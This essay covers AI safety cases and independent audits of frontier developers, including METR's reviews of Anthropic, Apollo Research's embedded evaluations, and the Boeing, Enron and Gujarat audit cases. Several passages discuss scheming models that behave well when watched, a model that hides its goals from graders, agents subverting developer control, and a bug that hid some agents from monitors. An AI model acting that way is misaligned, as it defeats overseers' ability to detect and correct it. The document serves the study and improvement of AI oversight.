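Bloomfield and Rushby developed a method called Assurance 2.0 to counter complacency and confirmation bias. Authors and reviewers can attach doubts, called defeaters, to any part of the argument. The author must refute each doubt with further argument and evidence, or openly accept it as a residual risk. Refuted doubts stay on file so a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the author refuted it.

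A reviewer of the hospital's case might record this doubt: "The agent could file a letter under the wrong patient, and a doctor could act on someone else's test result." Every line in the case could be true and the agent could still kill someone this way, because the case depended on an unstated assumption that the agent could do harm only by destroying records.

The developer might answer with a test in which the agent filed 30,000 letters without a mistake. But that result supports only the claim that the agent makes at most one mistake in 10,000 letters. At 2,000 letters a day, it could still misfile one every five days. A better answer would be a short program that blocks a letter from being filed unless the patient number and date of birth both match the record. The developer would then have to consider letters on which the hospital had printed the wrong patient's details.

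Assurance 2.0 is designed to make such gaps easier to see by allowing only five kinds of step:

- making a vague claim precise, such as by giving a figure for "acceptably safe";
- dividing a claim into parts;
- replacing a claim with a related one, such as moving from a copy of the database to the real one;
- calculating one figure from others;
- connecting a claim to evidence.

At each step, the sub-claims must together guarantee the claim above them. When the developer divides "the agent does not harm patients" into parts, it must also claim, and defend, that the parts cover every way the agent could cause harm. That claim would have been false in the original case.

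The method also involves judging how much a piece of evidence favours a claim over its rivals. Suppose the database refuses deletions during the day but allows them during nightly maintenance. The developer's 5,000 daytime attempts would have failed either way, so they are no evidence against this possibility. The developer would learn more from a few attempts at night than from another 5,000 during the day.

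Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. For the free AI assistant described earlier, one team could argue that its safeguards will prevent a biological attack while another argues that someone will get past them within a year. The second team would have a reason to look for the rare language that the filter handles badly. It should get credit for finding such problems. Otherwise, it may learn to write counter-cases that are easy to refute.

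### Stating confidence separately

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a safety case should establish both how safe the system is and how confident its assessors are in that judgement. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20.

The difference is large when the tolerated risk is very small. Suppose a developer argues that its assistant meets the limit of one catastrophe in ten million years, and is 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, the risk might be one in 1,000 a year. The 5% chance that it is wrong then adds a yearly risk of 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, which is 500 times the limit. Lowering the argument's figure from one in ten million to one in a billion would barely reduce this risk. The developer would have to become much more certain that the argument was right.

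Doubts about individual sub-claims also add up. If a developer is 95% confident in each of three sub-claims and needs them all, its confidence in the whole could be as low as 85%. With 20 such sub-claims, it would be about 36% if the doubts were independent (0.95²⁰), and could be zero in the worst case. Adding steps therefore tends to weaken an argument. Extra evidence helps when it supports an existing step or provides a separate route to the same conclusion.

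Assurance 2.0 sets a standard that frontier AI may not be able to meet. It requires each step to be so secure that nobody can conceive of new information that would overturn it. The hospital's developer might get close to this for an account that has no permission to delete, but nobody could for the claim that a chatbot's filter will withstand next year's attacks, because a successful attack is easy to imagine.

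A company that tried to follow the method would therefore end up with a list of doubts it could not refute. It could still accept them as residual risks and release the system, and the notation would not stop it from accepting a very large one. The list would be useful mainly because the board would have to read "we do not know whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test" before approving the release, and someone would have to sign for it.

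## Carrying out an independent audit

The person who takes responsibility for the doubts in a safety case usually works for the company that wants to release the system. An independent audit brings in someone from outside the company. However, the word "audit" is used for at least four different activities, and a company that has been through one can easily give the impression that it has passed another.

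### Four activities called audits

| Activity | What the auditor examines | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | One model's answers and actions | Part of the claim that a system is safe enough |
| Review of a report | The company's own account of its risks | The claim that a system is safe enough, if the facts in the report are right |
| Compliance check | Records of what staff did | The claim that the company followed its policy |
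| Assessment of the organisation | Models, security, decisions and use inside the company | Both claims, as far as scope and access allow |

Nobody needs an audit to confirm that a policy exists.

A test can show what a model is able to do, but it may not show the limit of its abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR also saw the model choose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. It judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

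Testers may also answer a narrower question than readers assume. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks to help judge whether AI was dramatically speeding up Anthropic's research. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. Someone who heard only that METR had evaluated the model before release might assume that it had checked both compliance and alignment.

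Some outside assessments depend heavily on information from the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on earlier research and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own.

A compliance check has the opposite weakness. Suppose a policy requires testing every six months. An auditor can confirm from the records that the company kept to the schedule, even if the tests were too easy to reveal anything.

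An assessment of the organisation can include harm that starts inside the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions. The exercise was broad, but it covered only this kind of risk.

### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its weapons filter screens every conversation with its AI model and stops at least 999 of every 1,000 attempts to get dangerous help.

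The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. This audit concerns misuse, but the scope still has to list everyone who can talk to the model, including employees and contractors.

An auditor can keep the scope definite by writing it as claims that could turn out to be false, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is doing this in a pilot at OpenAI. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), one of the four claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim.

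The **criteria** come next. These are the standards for judging what the auditor finds. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policy, the law and the best practice in the industry. They also want auditors to define their own measures instead of accepting the company's. In the example, the auditor has to decide whether "an attempt" means one question from a fixed list or an expert's week-long search for a way through.

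**Access** determines which claims the auditor can check. To test whether the filter screens every conversation, the auditor needs a list of every place the model runs, logs from each, and a record of when engineers switched the filter off. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting the most sensitive material by showing it only to a few members of the audit team on the company's premises, or by having an AI summarise it.

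**Interviews** can reveal things that nobody wrote down. The auditor might separately ask a filter engineer and the contractors' manager where the filter does not run, then check both answers against the logs. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts an example from METR's later work at Anthropic that a benchmark score would not have revealed. A researcher explained that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more.

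The auditor then runs **independent tests**. Suppose it draws 3,000 conversations at random and finds that the filter ran on all of them. It can then be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But suppose one conversation in 2,000 comes from a contractor, and the filter never runs for contractors. There is a 22% chance (0.9995³⁰⁰⁰) that the sample would include no contractor conversations, and the auditor would miss the gap.

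Sampling each group of users separately would reveal the gap, as long as the logs include the contractors' use. If they don't, the auditor needs a second source, such as the company's computing bills, to check whether the logs account for all the work the model did.

The auditor should report its findings separately from its conclusion, because a company can reach the right conclusion with a weak argument, and agreement alone would hide the weakness. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of evidence that came after the report, including METR's own tests of the model. It found that the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its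 small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The company usually sees a draft and can propose corrections. Brundage and colleagues want the company to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. METR published two versions of its February review. The original assessed the report as METR had received it, and the updated one took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended reading the original. Outsiders can compare the two versions to see what changed after the criticism.

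OpenAI asks its assessors for time to fix problems before they publish their findings, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but there is less reason to delay reporting a flaw in an argument.

The conclusion should state what the evidence does and does not cover. In the example, the auditor could report that in September the filter ran on every conversation sampled from five groups of users, and that the audit did not examine the copies of the model used in training.

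Finally, the auditor sets a **period of validity**. For the filter, the conclusion might last six months but lapse earlier if the developer changes the filter, admits a new group of users or learns of a successful attack. AISI suggests retesting after significant changes, such as connecting a model to new tools, and after outside advances that let users get more from it. Brundage and colleagues propose combining occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture with reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

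### What each assurance level takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about the filter even if only one of them checked it and the other took the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference.

| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Much of the information the company provides; the findings mainly concern a particular system | The best that existing audits achieved |
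| 2 | Less of what the company states; the auditor sees more non-public information and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Less again, but the auditor cannot fully rule out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Nothing that could hide a serious deception | Not yet feasible |

At level 1, an auditor might attack a copy of the filter and take the company's word that customers' conversations go through the same version. At level 2, it could compare that copy with the company's records of what is running and interview the engineers. At level 4, it would also have to rule out that someone had prepared false records for the audit.

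Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general. They think levels 3 and 4 need technology and organisations that do not exist yet, and they call for research and early trials to create them.

An auditor looking for deception has to show that nothing is missing. Suppose a company owns 500,000 AI chips and its records account for 98% of their available time. The other 2% is equivalent to 10,000 chips. That capacity may have been idle, or it may have been used to train an undisclosed model. To find out, the auditor would need a trustworthy way to measure what the chips were doing without copying the company's secrets.

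Even a simpler check can go unfinished. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

METR reviewed two parts of the same risk report and had very different access to each. The report is 186 pages long and covers events up to 15 July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

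In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the danger that AI acts against its developers' intentions in important settings, a risk Anthropic had raised from "very low" to "low". The reviewers worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who see only the report can find a gap in an argument or a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, but they cannot look for incidents the report omits.

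The November review concerned AI that automates AI research, and METR had much more information for it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also read the private version of the risk report. They did not request or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

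METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI had helped to double the rate of progress, which is Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

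| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for tasks with a clear specification | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index scores, other ways of doing the analysis | Between 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| Index scores, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

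The confidence interval includes 2, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether progress had doubled. The interval also understates the real uncertainty, because it reflects only how precisely METR knows each model's score. Brinsa reports that changing only the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed gives results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The comparison period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Models also get near-perfect scores on more and more of the benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

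METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. In the first case, Anthropic would have sped up less than its own scores suggest.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If progress is running at twice the old rate, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase of 1, so without AI progress would run at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was substantially uncertain about this estimate and thought other factors had influenced the speed-up in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

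In informal polls, employees gave much larger figures for their own work, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A programmer who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for it to run, and the idea may not work.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. These conclusions are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. In October, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

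METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes her as reading the evidence to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most, but not all, of the assessment team thought progress had roughly doubled. The central estimate was so close to the threshold, and the range around it so wide, that "plausible" seems the better word. Five days after METR published, Anthropic itself declared that it had met the threshold.

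### What the deeper access changed

The private report was less reassuring than the public one. Anthropic had publicly written that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was accurate, but a reader could have taken it to mean that the speed-up was not close to 2.

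METR also obtained scores for models that Anthropic had never released, and the dates when most employees could first use them. Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue from the public models alone that progress had jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Including the unreleased models makes that much harder to argue. Mowshowitz adds that the estimated acceleration rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when METR included the most recent of them.

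The deeper access did not change METR's view that catastrophic risk was low. Outsiders also had to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could at least compare its interpretation with those of the people who knew the data best. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

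Access does not explain every difference between the October and November reviews, because they covered different risks and the November team had more time. The comparison between the public and private wording is stronger evidence, since both versions describe the same thing. Reviewers with only the public report could not have known how close to 2 the company's estimate was.

### Testing a model before it is finished

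Outside testers have usually received a model after training, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm while only employees are using it, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. The paper adds that recent incidents, such as one involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught them.

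Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. In October 2026, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI extended the coverage. Testing the finished model would not have revealed which agents were unmonitored.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) also argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if its developers cannot follow its reasoning and it is careful enough to behave well whenever they are watching. A half-trained model may not be that careful yet. It might write in its reasoning that it will please the graders now to keep its own goals, then stop writing such things as training continues. Someone who tested only the final version would see good behaviour and nothing suspicious in the reasoning.

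Apollo Research proposes three ways to examine training. In a checkpoint test, the evaluator tests copies of the model saved at various points during training. In a data inspection, it looks at the examples, tasks and rewards that shaped the model, to see whether training rewarded scheming. In a process review, it studies what the developer did each time something went wrong.

Process reviews examine training decisions that would not be visible in the finished model. Suppose a developer notices alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains it on more agreeable examples. The fix may remove the bad goal, or it may only teach the model not to mention it. If each fix independently has a 10% chance of only hiding a problem, ten fixes have a 65% chance of hiding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰), even though each decision may be reasonable.

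Developers have good reason to worry about their secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits in a few sentences, such as the design of an algorithm. A company can protect its training data by having evaluators work on its own computers and limiting how much they can copy. Once an evaluator has learned how an algorithm works, only a confidentiality agreement protects it. Apollo Research therefore suggests starting with old training runs, or a short stretch of training in which the model's behaviour changed sharply.

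These assessments do not have to delay a release, because evaluators can work while training continues. Access is the larger obstacle, because companies hesitate to give it to outsiders who lack expertise, and outsiders need it to develop that expertise.

Apollo Research admits it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training. Nobody has yet seen a fully scheming model emerge in practice, so the signs are not known for sure. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments, which gives it an interest in companies wanting them. But its argument about harm inside AI companies does not depend on scheming. An agent with access to a company's systems can do damage through an ordinary mistake months before release, which is reason enough to start testing earlier.

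Apollo Research has begun to put this into practice with a pilot at OpenAI, described in its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six Apollo staff will spend four months examining training, evaluations and internal use. The final version still needs testing, since that is the version the public will use.

### How audits go wrong

A narrow audit can be accurate and still mislead people about the company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. A favourable review would show that those tests are good, but not whether someone could steal the model. An auditor who relies on the company's own documents can also miss what they leave out. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of the main threat models in its risk report, so a reviewer could endorse every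 section without considering that danger.

A company that chooses the criteria for its own audit can make the audit easier to pass. Anthropic had revised its threshold for automated research before METR's review, so METR had to judge the company against the revised threshold. METR reduced its dependence on that threshold by publishing its estimate of the speed itself. If Anthropic changes the threshold again, readers can compare the new version with the same estimate, whereas an auditor that had reported only "passed" or "failed" would have to repeat the assessment.

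Results can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR published its view of the mid-July models on 5 November, 16 weeks later. If the rate of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much progress as 32 weeks at the old rate. METR partly addressed this with a separate report assessing the speed of research as of October. Most audits have no such additional report, so auditors should state the date of their evidence as prominently as their conclusions.

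There are also too few people who can do this work. The Frontier Model Forum describes the field of outside assessors as "relatively nascent", and the same few organisations appear repeatedly. METR's assessment at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If twelve companies each needed a similar assessment every quarter, that would require about 30 full-time specialists for this one question, and more to assess the risks of biological weapons and model theft.

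Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and suggest that several organisations share an audit when none has all the necessary skills. Until there are more specialists, auditors will have to choose which claims to check. They should start with the claims that matter most to the release decision, and list any they did not check.

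## Judging whether the auditor is independent

An auditor with all the access it needs may still write a gentle report, because it could lose the next contract if it wrote a harsh one. An auditor is independent to the extent that it can publish an unfavourable conclusion without losing money, access or a future job. Seven questions help show where a company could apply pressure.

| Question | Reassuring answer | Warning sign |
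|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | An outside body, or board members who do not run the company | The managers whose work it will examine |
| Who pays? | A shared fund, at a fixed fee | The company, which also buys or sells other services |
| Who can dismiss it or end its access? | An outside body, for reasons listed in advance | The company, at any time |
| Who sets the scope? | The auditor, which can follow up surprises | The company |
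| Who can redact or veto the report? | The company can remove secrets, and the auditor can explain what effect that had | The company can block publication |
| What ties do the auditor's staff have? | They disclose them, and nobody holds shares or a job offer | Nobody asks |
| Who checks the auditor? | Someone who repeats part of its work | Nobody |

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report has a 40% chance of ending the contract, it costs the auditor $2 million on average. A soft report might have a 5% chance of being exposed, which might cost the auditor $10 million in lost business, or $0.5 million on average. The soft report therefore costs less, unless the chance of exposure rises above 20% or the developer can no longer end the contract.

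Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately, but the result is much the same if developers keep rehiring lenient auditors and dropping strict ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty reading from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

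The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so US law lets it delegate some of the checks. From 2009, a unit of Boeing employees approved much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. These employees were supposed to represent the regulator, but Boeing selected and paid them.

Boeing first designed its MCAS software to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at high speed. In 2016 it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change. Key certification engineers, and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed, said they did not. The FAA's engineers examined MCAS in detail only after the first crash.

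In September 2020 a House of Representatives committee reported on a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly. The pilot considered the result catastrophic. FAA guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In 2013 Boeing staff decided not to describe MCAS to outsiders as a new function, because doing so might mean more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed. In a 2016 survey of such representatives, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure.

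In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. As a result, the FAA left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and U.S. airlines' manuals did not mention it.

The FAA had the power to refuse approval but lacked information that some of its representatives inside Boeing had. Those representatives depended on Boeing for their careers.

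Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and companies may not interfere with their work. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. Before it delegates decisions about critical design features, the FAA must also check the assumptions about how pilots will react. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate, particularly through decisions about salaries and layoffs.

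### Financial audits before and after 2002

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts from investors. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. A strict audit would have put both sums at risk. Andersen also audited WorldCom, a telephone company that collapsed in 2002 after an accounting fraud of about $11 billion.

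Around the time of Enron's collapse, large accounting firms checked one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable report. A firm that criticised a rival could expect to be criticised when its own turn came.

In July 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, appoints the board's five members, and most of the board's money comes from a levy on listed companies. The board registers audit firms, sets standards and can fine or ban a firm. Its inspectors visit the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years.

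The Act also changed the relationship between companies and their auditors. A committee of independent directors, rather than the chief executive, hires the auditor. Auditors may not sell their clients services such as bookkeeping, and the partner in charge must hand over after five years. A firm cannot audit a company for a year after a member of its audit team becomes that company's finance chief. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a PCAOB rule that also requires an audit firm to list in writing any relationships that might reasonably bear on its independence, before it accepts a client and every year afterwards.

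The company still chooses its auditor and pays for the audit, and weak audits remain common. In 46% of the audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The rate across all audits is lower, because inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. But before 2002, nobody outside the profession collected such figures.

An auditor's overseer can also be compromised. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after its staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, planned to inspect and improved the files before the inspections. Some of the information came through people KPMG had hired from the PCAOB.

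### The pollution audits in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the companies they audit. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory picked and paid its own auditor.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

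- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- other technicians repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, such as dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Out of every 100 factories, 93 passed the audit, and at most 41 of those met the limit. The audits were almost worthless as evidence, because a pass raised the chance that a factory met the limit from 41%, the share of all factories that did, to at most 44%.

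Under the new system tested by Duflo and colleagues, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The system also led factories to pollute less, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a modest drop compared with the usual differences between factories.

The repeated measurements made lying risky, because an auditor who falsified five readings had a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that a technician would repeat at least one of them.

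The lesson for AI is limited in two ways. First, the researchers made several changes together, so the main result does not show what random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. Second, one technician can repeat another's measurement of chimney smoke using the same method, but a team repeating METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed could make different but equally reasonable assumptions and get a different number.

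### What the AI companies promised and what they signed

In September 2026 Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, "ongoing, employee-like access". According to Charnock and colleagues, he promised them desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could redact material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, dangerous to security or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee level" access.

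Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun work and would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. The table compares three of these arrangements.

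| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, on company equipment | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and safety-case documents |
| Publication | METR publishes its assessments | Two reports | One report, with no results about internal-only models |
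| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in the assessment that METR published in November | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

Anthropic has kept fairly close to its pledge on access. Its right to redact was broader than Amodei had described, because it covered any non-public information instead of four listed kinds. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

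OpenAI has moved further from its chief executive's promise. Its assessors get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman offered. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may have met its weaker commitment in an accord at the White House, but not Altman's own. The gap may narrow, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027.

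Two of OpenAI's conditions could keep important findings from the public. Under one, Apollo Research may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistaken remark but could also keep a true statement out of the report if no document supports it. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

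The other condition stops Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and the public will have to rely on that committee to act on the unpublished ones.

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who will work on site and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It needs some control over who enters its offices, but it could use the same power to keep out a persistent critic. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused, so outsiders can see whether it refuses many. METR has more freedom in its OpenAI pilot. It can set its own priorities when looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

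The financial arrangements also differ. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. METR has traditionally refused payment from developers for its evaluations but accepted free use of their models.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, directly. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's criteria for independence rule out evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but like Enron's auditor, it has a second, profitable relationship with its client.

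Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than to auditing, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire's motives, but an assessor whose client might one day buy it has a strong reason to stay on good terms with that client.

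### The dispute over capture

Critics of embedded evaluation worry about capture, in which an auditor comes to share the outlook or interests of the company it audits. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. He also considers METR too small for the job and notes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

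Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises AEF-1, a standard that evaluators have written for themselves. Published by the AI Evaluator Forum, it sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. In his reading, its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, while the standard is lenient about family and friends and lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also argues that it cannot deal with the hope of future access, which may influence even an evaluator who takes no money.

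That last objection is hard to answer. An organisation that exists to study frontier models can do little without access from the companies that own them, so losing that access could hurt it as much as losing a large contract would hurt an accounting firm.

Supporters reply that outsiders cannot check anything important without access. In March 2026 a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. The employee's findings included a bug that had kept the monitors from seeing agents started by other agents.

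Supporters also argue, with some justification, that redactions do little harm if the auditor can disclose them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Charnock and colleagues note that an earlier METR report, on four developers, left out some supporting context without marking every omission.

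A third reply is that several evaluators can check one another. This works only if they examine the same claim. OpenAI's four assessors each have their own subject, though Apollo Research and METR overlap somewhat on training, so most findings will each come from a single team. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that repeatable tests and expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). With repeatable tests, a second team could check the first team's results without spending months inside the company.

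METR's record is some evidence against capture. It has published findings unfavourable to Anthropic, including criticism of the reasoning in the company's February risk report. But it also agreed that catastrophic risk was low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

Gyges is right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside large banks, but those supervisors are government employees whom a bank cannot remove. An evaluator without that authority can still usefully inform the public and the board, as long as nobody mistakes this for regulation.

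### Which remedies would help

Pooled funding and assigned auditors have the best evidence behind them. Developers could pay into a fund in proportion to their spending on computing, and an outside body could use the money to hire auditors and assign them to companies. Pooling the money would accomplish little if each company still picked its own auditor, because the auditor would want to please the company to be picked again.

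Random assignment worked in Gujarat with hundreds of factories, but frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers and very few qualified evaluators, so the same organisations would be paired repeatedly. Developers would also demand a right to reject people who posed a security risk. The assigning body could accept objections only for reasons on a fixed list, and publish how often each company objected.

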